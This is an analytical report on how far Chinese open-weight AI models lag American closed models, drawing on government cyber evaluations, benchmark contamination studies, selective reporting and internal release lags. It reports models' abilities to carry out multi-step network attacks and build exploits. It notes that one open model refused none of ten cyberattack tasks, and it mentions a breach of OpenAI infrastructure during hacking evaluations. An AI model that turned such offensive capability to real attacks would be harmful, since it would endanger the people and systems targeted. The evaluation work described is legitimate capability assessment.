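Estimates disagree less when the comparison is restricted to one field, but they still disagree. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, ranging from amateur to expert level, and on simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack alone. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a network with a 32-step attack path, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI's range of four to seven months therefore comes from two tests of a single model.

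DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than that range suggests. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it fell below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

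*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of joint tests by the British and American institutes. On the 32-step network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole path once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can develop a working attack from a known flaw, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent.

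K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all involve flaws in one component of the Chrome browser. The other models' scores draw on more tests and more kinds of skill, so K3's score has a wider margin of error. "Significantly below" the frontier can also describe a wide range of gaps. When CAISI ran ExploitBench for its GLM-5.2 assessment, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. The runs aren't strictly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in that one, but K3 was evidently much closer to GPT-5.5 than to Mythos Preview. The network test is separate evidence that K3 was behind by a large margin.

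The joint assessment doesn't give a lag in months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* plausibly interprets it as consistent with UK AISI's range of four to seven months. But UK AISI had warned that its range didn't predict whether open models would soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

By October they apparently hadn't. In August Z.ai had said that GLM-5.3, which it trained specifically for such work, was very capable at finding and exploiting flaws, and Axios described it as nearly as good at hacking as American AI. Epoch AI's cyber index placed it six to seven months behind. That puts the August model level with the best closed models of January or February, before the April jump. A model that far behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that had been published but not yet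 distributed into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

### Does the gap move in cycles?

An average lag is useful only if the lag is fairly steady. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that it isn't. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling from 2022, reasoning from 2024 and agentic work from 2025. Each era begins when a leading company introduces a new kind of model and pulls ahead. Other developers then work out how it did so, copy the advance and close the gap.

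Cloutier and colleagues used different benchmarks for each era and measured how long open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model. The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek R1 matched it 8.5 months later. The agentic era began with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

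Three eras are very few to base a rule on, and the halving depends on which model is chosen to start an era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the agentic era started with GPT-5.2, the gap would have fallen from eight and a half months to six, a drop of much less than half. Catching up with the first model of an era also didn't mean catching up with the frontier. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, American companies had already released several stronger models. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their scores. K3 beats Fable 5 on them, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

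Other evidence supports part of the argument. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. DeepSeek R1 followed o1-preview by only four months, though it didn't fully catch up. Open models were clearly catching up faster in the reasoning era than in the GPT-4 era.

If the lag were steady, the gap in ECI points should stay roughly constant as long as the frontier keeps advancing at the same pace. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 was about 3 points behind the best American model. OpenAI's o3 widened the gap to more than 7 points in April, in the middle of the reasoning era rather than at its start. Epoch AI's May 2026 scores show little sign of a new cycle. Opus 4.5 did not lead the index when it came out, and the best Chinese model was then 7.6 points behind the best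 American one. Over the next five months the gap varied between about 6 and 9.5 points, and on April 23, 2026, after the release of GPT-5.5 Pro, it was 7.8.

Cloutier and colleagues could reply that a new kind of ability shows up first on new kinds of tests, so an index built largely from older tests will reflect it late. The best current example is the April jump in cyber ability. Open models were four to seven months behind before the jump, and GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind in August. The lag may not really have grown, because UK AISI and Epoch AI used different tests. So far the record fits a lag of several months that varies irregularly better than it fits regular cycles that halve in length each time. An analyst should still distrust a short lag measured just before or after the leader introduces something new.

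### Late 2026

The newest reports are mostly about whether Chinese developers can keep up their pace. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the launch could slip to early 2027 or later. The headline of Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gives a lag of up to nine months, which is a warning about what may happen rather than a new measurement.

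Longer intervals between releases would raise the measured lag even if every new model came out as close to the frontier as before. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases every six months and six months old if it releases every twelve, so the longer interval adds three months to the company's average lag. The national gap would grow by less if Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai released strong models in between.

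On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times its size. In July, scaling01's trend line projected that Z.ai would reach the level of Mythos Preview on December 31, 2026. Because GLM-5.5 is delayed, GLM-5.4 would need an ECI of about 161 for Z.ai to meet that date.

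## How far can benchmark scores be trusted?

Z.ai sells GLM-5.4, so its description of the model is not independent. When it released GLM-5.2, Z.ai said the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI then ran GLM-5.2 on its own private software test and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai and CAISI can both be reporting honestly, because they used different tests.

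Benchmark scores can mislead in four ways, three of which make a model look better than it is. The first is contamination, where the benchmark's tasks, or close copies, were in the training data, so the model may partly remember the answers. Second, a developer may train a model for a known test by having it practise on thousands of similar tasks, though not the actual ones. Third, a developer may report selectively, publishing accurate scores but leaving out the bad ones. The fourth problem, weak elicitation, makes a model look worse than it is because the evaluator uses a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too small a computing budget.

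### Contamination

SWE-Bench Verified is the best-studied case. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems and keeping 500. Each problem is a real bug in a public project such as Django, a toolkit for building websites, and a model passes if its fix passes a set of tests. The original programmers' fix is also public, and AI developers routinely train models on whole projects like these, so a model may have been trained on the answer even if no one intended to cheat.

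OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains why the company dropped its own benchmark. All the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original repair for some tasks. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and according to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), flawed tests rather than the model's limitations caused 59.4 percent of the failures. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the original repairs might struggle to score much above 84 percent. In CAISI's July results, two American models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, scored 90 and 87 percent. Those scores are a reason to check for memorisation, but they don't prove it, because a flawed test may still accept some correct repairs and CAISI counts test cases passed instead of problems solved.

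One way to check for leakage is to test whether a model can supply details of a task that it wasn't given. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, gave models a task's identifying label and then its problem description piece by piece, but no access to the code. Human experts judged whether the answers contained details that weren't in the prompt. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65 percent of the tasks, and on more than 18 percent it recalled parts of the actual repair or its tests. Recall rates need a baseline, however, because a model can also guess correctly. *Cross-Context Verification* cites earlier work in which models named the right file up to 76 percent of the time on SWE-Bench projects, but also up to 53 percent on other projects.

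Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, work more like forensic investigators. They first ask whether a project was in the training data, which developers rarely disclose. They pick snippets of code that recur within the project, are rare elsewhere and are hard to guess from the preceding lines, and have the model complete them. If it completes k of n snippets, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is

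p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀^i · (1 − P₀)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n

where P₀ is the success rate on projects the model has never seen. With P₀ at 0.1, seven hits in 20 would happen by luck about once in 400 times. (The formula treats the snippets as independent, which is only roughly true.) They then check whether the repair was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. If both answers are yes, the task counts as contaminated.

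The method worked well on three models whose training data is known. Wu and colleagues then removed contaminated tasks from the results on two public leaderboards, and the top ten entries lost more than a fifth of their score on medium-difficulty tasks. The loss shrank from 40 percent in 2023 to 5 percent in 2025, which they attribute to newer models generalising better. The remaining tasks may differ from the removed ones in ways other than contamination, since a repair that later disappeared from a project may have been in an unusually messy part of it.

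Chen and colleagues kept the same tasks but disguised the code. They reworded the problem, reordered and rewrote parts of the program, and consistently renamed its components (Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite"). The program still behaved the same way and had the same bug.

| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Fall in points | Average actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 20 → 33 |
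| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 11 → 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 46 → 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 51 → 92 |

To test whether the disguise simply made the tasks harder, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) both with and without the disguise. This control is encouraging but weak, because a proportional drop as large as the earlier one would have been only four or five tasks.

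The disguise also removes some real knowledge. Knowing Django well makes a programmer better at fixing it, and the same is true of a model. This may be why Chen and colleagues still found large drops in recent models' scores, while Wu and colleagues found that leaked repairs had almost stopped mattering by 2025.

The DeepSeek model's score fell least. However, Google's model was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, and DeepSeek's kept its score partly by taking twice as many steps. The experiment does not support the idea that Chinese developers' SWE-Bench scores depend more on memorisation than American developers' scores do.

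### Training for a known test

A model trained on tasks like those in a benchmark gets better at such tasks, so its score is accurate but is a weaker guide to how well it does other work. Researchers find this kind of training harder to detect than contamination because there is no leaked answer to look for.

After abandoning SWE-Bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark for flaws too. Models certainly became better at programming in that time, but the scores alone can't show how much of the rise came from optimizing for the test.

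Keeping a benchmark's problems private helps only if the developers being tested can't see them either. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and then used its o3 model's results on it as evidence of a breakthrough. OpenAI and the benchmark's creator kept their partnership secret until o3's release, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems.

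To check whether developers target certain benchmarks, analysts can estimate each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks that developers seem to optimise for and once from others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this with nine benchmarks of the first kind and ten of the second. It compared the gap between the two estimates with the gaps from random splits of the benchmarks, and found no statistically significant evidence of targeting or strategic reporting. With so few benchmarks, the comparison could probably have detected only a large effect.

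### Selective reporting

Developers usually choose which benchmarks to include in a release announcement. *GardenBench* (2026) points out that they can publish the ones on which a model does well and leave out the rest. Readers can check for this by looking for missing results. For example, Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, resistance to attack or safeguards.

Developers can also choose which version of a model to use for each benchmark. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Every published score could then be real even though no single model achieved them all.

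*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Scores depend partly on luck, so the best of several tends to be a lucky one. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points, enough to turn an even match into one that the higher-ranked model should win 64 percent of the time. Tests on the real site confirmed that submitting several versions helps even when they are identical or nearly identical.

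Some developers now remove suspect results themselves. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-Bench benchmarks for signs of memorisation when it released Opus 4.7 and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. This makes the scores more credible, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic's screening, and the scores are no longer comparable with a rival's scores on the full set of problems.

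### Elicitation and self-reported scores

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to set out its explanation and answer. Without that prompt, the same model scored 5 to 10 percent lower. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) lists other choices that affect scores, including the software that gives a model its tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computation allowed. Developers' reports often describe these choices too briefly for readers to tell whether a score is close to the model's true ability.

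In *Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue, a fellow of the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared developers' benchmark scores with those independent evaluators reported for the same model on the same benchmark. Across 194 such pairs, the developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95 percent interval: 3.5 to 6.6). This gap did not differ to a statistically significant degree between American and Chinese developers.

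The data came from Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' own scores. *How We Built This*, the project's methods page, explains that a language model matched the names of models and benchmarks across the three, and repeated doubtful matches three times. Only 15 benchmarks had enough overlap to be useful. In the page's example, two scores for the model MiMo-V2-Flash on a science benchmark differ by 0.2 points. The page describes this gap as typical, which is hard to reconcile with a mean difference of 5.0 unless a minority of large discrepancies raises the mean. Donahue's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including arbitrary rules for excluding outliers.

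The finding about the two countries is also weak, because the data can't establish whether Chinese developers exaggerate more or the two groups are equally accurate. The project's home page gives a p-value of 0.29, while Donahue's page about the project gives 0.13, and neither is significant. The published interval implies that individual pairs vary by about 11 points around the mean, so even if half the pairs were Chinese and half American, a test like this would miss a real difference of three points about half the time.

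The five-point difference mostly reflects set-up, plus any selection of favourable runs. It does not measure contamination either, because a model that has memorised a benchmark will do well on it whoever runs the test, and subtracting one score from the other cancels that effect. A single prompt changed GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by about as much.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight?

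DeepSeek's technical report made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks, which covered five domains, before seeing the results. Two were held out, meaning their tasks are unpublished so that developers can't train on them. These were PortBench, which CAISI built, and a non-public part of the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2, although a few outside companies may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

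| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
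| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests and on FrontierScience, so DeepSeek's claim of near parity holds for questions that resemble a written exam. V4 was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks, but more than 30 points behind on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges. Because CAISI gives the five domains equal weight, those three would carry half the weight in a score based on these nine benchmarks alone. The eight-month figure therefore depends heavily on a few tests, and CAISI estimated V4's result on one of them, the hacking challenges, from a subset of the questions.

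Results differ most sharply between the two software benchmarks. V4 was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but 34 points behind on PortBench. GLM-5.2 repeated the pattern two months later, scoring 75 percent on SWE-Bench Verified and 42 percent on PortBench.

CAISI ran V4 on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It did not dispute DeepSeek's calculations. Most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates comes from which benchmarks CAISI and DeepSeek used.

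CAISI's earlier tests of Chinese models had found a similar split. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds that the study's measured scores differed from developers' own, particularly in software engineering. In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 93 percent to GPT-5's 92 on the SMT 2025 mathematics contest. It trailed GPT-5 56 percent to 63 on SWE-Bench Verified and 40 to 74 on Cybench, a set of hacking problems. CAISI considered it the best Chinese model of its time but only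 a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

### Private tests are also different tests

Open-weight models trail closed models by more on private benchmarks than on public ones. The researchers who run the WeirdML benchmark provide the broadest evidence of this gap. They compared the two groups on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. The difference between public and private results may not be a reliable measure of contamination.

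For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. They measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. DeepSeek R1, for example, crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview, and each counted as a gap of that length. The result is based on about 110 such crossings. Many models were missing from many benchmarks, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether a crossing was really the first. The researchers overruled it in several cases, always to include a crossing it had rejected.

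If a private test is simply harder, both sides will reach a given score later, so the gap in months should stay about the same. Differences in the kind of task don't cancel out like this. The public benchmarks were mostly exam questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, while the private ones included abstract puzzles, long software tasks and questions about very long texts. All three benchmarks that the researchers classed as reasoning were private, so nobody can tell from these data whether reasoning or secrecy made the gap larger.

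The public and private benchmarks also differed in who did the testing. Six of the nine public benchmarks used at least some scores that developers or other outsiders had submitted, often with varying set-ups. On the private benchmarks, some errors probably exaggerated the gap between open and closed models. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and a faulty installation there can lower a score. OpenAI had access to much of FrontierMath, and closed-model developers may have seen ARC's puzzles when their models took the test, which could have inflated the closed models' scores. The researchers suspect that open models are even further behind on real work than on private tests, though they call this speculation.

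CAISI's own table gives reason for caution about concluding that V4 and GLM-5.2 memorised SWE-Bench Verified, which is public. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 73 percent on that test and 41 on PortBench, almost the same as the two Chinese models. If the drop between the tests proved that they had memorised the public one, it would prove the same of GPT-5.4 mini. All three may have memorised it to some extent, since Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini relies heavily on familiar code. But PortBench also produces much wider gaps between models. GPT-5.5, which like GPT-5.4 mini is an OpenAI model, beat it by 8 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 37 on PortBench.

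The tasks are different too. In SWE-Bench Verified, a model repairs an existing program, often with a small change. In PortBench, a model rebuilds a whole command-line tool in another programming language and is scored by how many hidden tests the new version passes. A model that makes occasional mistakes can still repair many small faults but may never finish a large program.

Chinese models also do badly on some tests that anyone can download. V4 was 39 points behind GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. On ExploitBench, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious kind of break-in, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models managed it on 20 on average. Because both tests are public, secrecy can't explain these gaps. The gaps suggest that Chinese models are weakest at long tasks with many dependent steps, and this weakness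 probably explains some of the difference between public and private results.

A cleaner test of contamination would be to split similar tasks at random, publish one half, keep the other secret, and compare the same models' scores on both. Chen and colleagues came close to this by disguising the tasks, and in their test American models' scores fell at least as much as DeepSeek's.

### Criticism of the government testers

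A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* gave an uncharitable summary of the V4 evaluation: "US models do best on benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter thought Chinese testers might well reach the opposite conclusion, because testers can skew the result by overlooking faults in the testing of some models more than others.

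The American government has a stake in the results. When NIST published the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited President Trump's policy and said that "American AI dominates". Because CAISI commits to its benchmarks in advance, it can't drop tests that Chinese models win, but it can still choose domains in which those models are known to be weak.

Still, CAISI's results don't suggest that it set out to make Chinese models look bad. Only PortBench fits the commenter's description, and V4 did nearly as badly on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to a private foundation. CAISI also built versions of the three mathematics contests, and V4 almost matched GPT-5.5 on them. It reported that V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It put GLM-5.2 about six months behind, while Epoch AI's trend line gives more than eight.

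A more technical complaint concerns limits on computing budgets. CAISI stopped each attempt at a PortBench or hacking task after a million weighted tokens, and each attempt at a SWE-Bench task after 500,000. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. Those the model writes count in full and new input tokens count at 23 percent, plus another 2 percent each time the model reads any input token. A model that thinks at length uses up its allowance sooner, so it may be stopped before it reaches an answer it would eventually have found.

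The SWE-Bench limit probably mattered little. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash used an average of about 1.05 million input tokens and 14,500 output tokens per task. Even if all the input had been new, that would come to about 276,000 weighted tokens, little more than half the limit. But V4 Pro at its highest reasoning setting may use far more than V4 Flash did, and the longest attempts would have used more than the average. There is no similar evidence for PortBench, where the gap was much larger.

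UK AISI says its cyber tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to find the prompts and tools that suit them best. American companies tune their own models and often advise testers, so ordinary settings may not suit all models equally well. The institute normally allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on short tasks. When it raised the limit to 50 million on a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed model as before. The higher limit therefore didn't change the estimated lag on those tasks, though better prompts or tools might.

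CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, the systems around a model that block dangerous requests, when it compared them with GLM-5.2 and in the joint tests of Kimi K3. Open-weight models have no such safeguards when someone runs them on their own machine, and GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building a cyberattack. With the American safeguards on, the tests would have measured how often they blocked requests rather than what the models could do. CAISI was right to switch them off for judging which country's developers can build the more capable model, but the results overstate the American lead in what a hacker can actually use, because the public can't get these models with the safeguards off.

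## What do public releases miss when the best models stay inside the company?

Analysts date a model from the day its developer announces or releases it. By then the developer's own staff have usually been using it for weeks or months. This delay, called the release lag, distorts the measured gap between two rivals if one waits longer.

### Correcting the gap

Suppose the leader has a working model on date L and releases it a months later. The follower has an equally strong model on date F and releases it b months later. Outsiders see only the releases, which are (F + b) − (L + a) apart. The gap between the two models coming into existence is F − L, so

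true gap = public gap + a − b

If both developers wait three months, the lags cancel out and the public gap is correct.

Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, and the company announced it on April 7, so the delay between internal use and announcement (a) was six weeks. If a follower's delay is two weeks, the correction adds four weeks to the public gap, so a gap of eight months becomes almost nine. Six weeks may be slightly too long. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the time between Anthropic's internal deployment of Mythos and its publication of test results at one month, which would halve the correction.

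Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without releasing it publicly. Fable 5, a public Anthropic model with almost the same estimated capability, was less than two months old in mid-July, so it came out in mid-May at the earliest. An analyst who counts only models that anyone can use would date that level of ability more than eleven weeks late.

OpenAI held some earlier models back for much longer. According to Buck, it finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before release. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025, almost four months later, according to Epoch AI's data. The table applies the correction to these models, assuming the Chinese developer waited two weeks.

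| American model | Time held back (a) | Public gap until a Chinese model passed it | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 7 months | 14 months | About 20 months |
| o3 | At least 3.8 months | 9.4 months | At least 12.8 months |
| Mythos Preview | 1.4 months | 11 months (scaling01's forecast) | About 12 months |

The GPT-4 figure is probably too high, because a model needs more training after pretraining before it is very useful. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April may also have differed from the one it described in December.

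A ten-month lag for o1 would be harder to defend. Buck counts from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed inside OpenAI, to the release of o1 in September 2024. On that count, DeepSeek R1 was about fourteen months behind instead of four. But Q* was an early stage of the work, so the ten months measure how long OpenAI kept a research direction secret. Such secrecy can still matter more than an ordinary release lag. If rivals start copying an advance only once they learn of it, each month of secrecy delays them by a month, which widens the true gap without changing the public one.

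The follower's lag is the weakest part of the calculation, because very little is public about how long Chinese developers use their models before releasing them. Epoch AI's data list the same date for the publication and release of DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. This rules out a long wait between announcement and release, but the models could have been in use in-house long before then. Moonshot and Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 by about two weeks, but that doesn't show how long they had used the models internally either. The two-week lag in the table is therefore an assumption. If Chinese developers wait two months, the correction for Mythos Preview becomes negative, and the public figure overstates the American lead by almost three weeks.

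Epoch AI's figures have the same weakness, because its index dates models by release. Its average lag of four months for open-weight models is probably too short if closed developers hold their models back longer than open developers do. Outsiders can't correct the average, because they would need in-house dates for dozens of models.

An official who wants to compare what Anthropic's staff can use today with what a Chinese developer has released would add *a* to the public gap and ignore *b*, because the follower's unreleased models aren't part of that comparison.

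### Are developers waiting longer?

Buck thinks competition now pushes companies to release most models soon after they finish training and testing them. OpenAI's lead has shrunk since ChatGPT came out, and he doubts that it could still hold back a leading model for seven months.

Buck estimates that working inside a leading AI company is about as useful as being able to see 2.5 months into the future. The median estimate among the employees he asked was similar. This is a guess about how useful private information is to someone trying to make AI safe, so it can't simply replace *a* in the formula. He says the most valuable information is how companies train models to behave well and how they respond when something goes wrong, followed by early knowledge of what models can do. Buck also talks to company researchers all the time, so an analyst or a foreign government without such contacts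 would be further behind than he is.

Even insiders know mainly about their own company, and sometimes only part of it. DeepSeek V3 was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies.

Other events of 2026 suggest that caution is making release lags longer. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public. In an essay on November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A pause in evaluation can hide a company's lead by delaying the release of a model that already exists, but a pause in training reduces the lead itself because it delays the model's development.

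Both accounts could be right, because one concerns the wait to hear about a model and the other the wait to use it. News of Mythos Preview reached the public within about six weeks, much sooner than news of GPT-4 did, but most people still couldn't use it. An analyst who dates a model by its announcement gets a shorter lag, but must rely on the developer's own test results until outsiders get access.

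Buck expects the competitive pressure to weaken if one company pulls far ahead, for example because its AI is speeding up its research. That company could keep its best models for internal use and sell weaker ones. Public releases would then be least reliable as a measure of its lead at the time when governments most wanted to know it. A California law, SB 53, already requires companies to report every three months on the risks of models they use internally. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so they inform officials more than rivals.

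### Traces of unreleased models

Developers often give some evidence of models they haven't released. The most detailed kind is a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview, so outsiders could estimate how it compared with other models without using it. Other evidence shows little more than that a system exists. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician in its data as unreleased, with a date of May 8, 2026, but gives no capability score.

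Leaks can reveal a model before its release. In early December 2025, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told colleagues that a model codenamed Garlic was doing well on the company's own coding and reasoning tests compared with Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Outsiders learned which rivals OpenAI was measuring itself against, but the claim rested only on internal scores, which Chen had reason to present favourably to his staff. When GPT-5.2 came out that month, outsiders couldn't agree on whether it was Garlic.

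Mathematical proofs are stronger evidence, because anyone with the training can check them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's newest models began to solve long-open problems. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that, after the company switched to one new model, the solutions appeared one after another in a single thread on its internal chat. A correct proof shows that the system can do at least that much mathematics, but not how many attempts failed or how much computing the successful one took. It may not even show which model produced it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw could only guess that the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, had been solved by GPT-6.2 Astra or by an internal model with the same pretraining.

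Incident reports can reveal abilities that a developer would not advertise. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, points to OpenAI's report on a breach of its own infrastructure on July 19, during hacking evaluations called ExploitGym. A report like this shows that some model could do real damage by that date. A rival would also have to know how good the defences were to judge how capable the model was.

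Companies also publish figures on their own use of AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues from standard economic assumptions that this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. A rival who took the eightfold increase in code for an eightfold speed-up in research would be badly wrong. Even the lower figure depends on the economic model and covers only the help researchers get from coding agents.

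METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later examined, from inside the company, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so a rival can at least learn what kinds of information Anthropic considers worth protecting.

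A chart of capability scores that survived the redactions includes some unnamed models, which dprkay tried to identify. Model 2 and Model 3 Early each have the same date as a public model, so dprkay takes each to be a version of the same pretrained model as its public match. The versions differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's rate of 29 points a year. Model 4 is probably a Mythos model, judging by its timing and high score. If these guesses are right, some of Anthropic's unreleased versions scored very close to what the public already had.

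Outsiders disagree about how much the METR assessment added. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, argues that ordinary public scores had already shown Anthropic's acceleration. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have been later than OpenAI to scale up reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. In that case, the doubling would not be evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. By contrast, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that the assessment, taken at face value, means AI is speeding up AI research much more than he had realised or expected.

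So an outsider could measure Anthropic's pace from public scores and still be wrong about its cause, and the cause matters more for predicting future progress. Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the question, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

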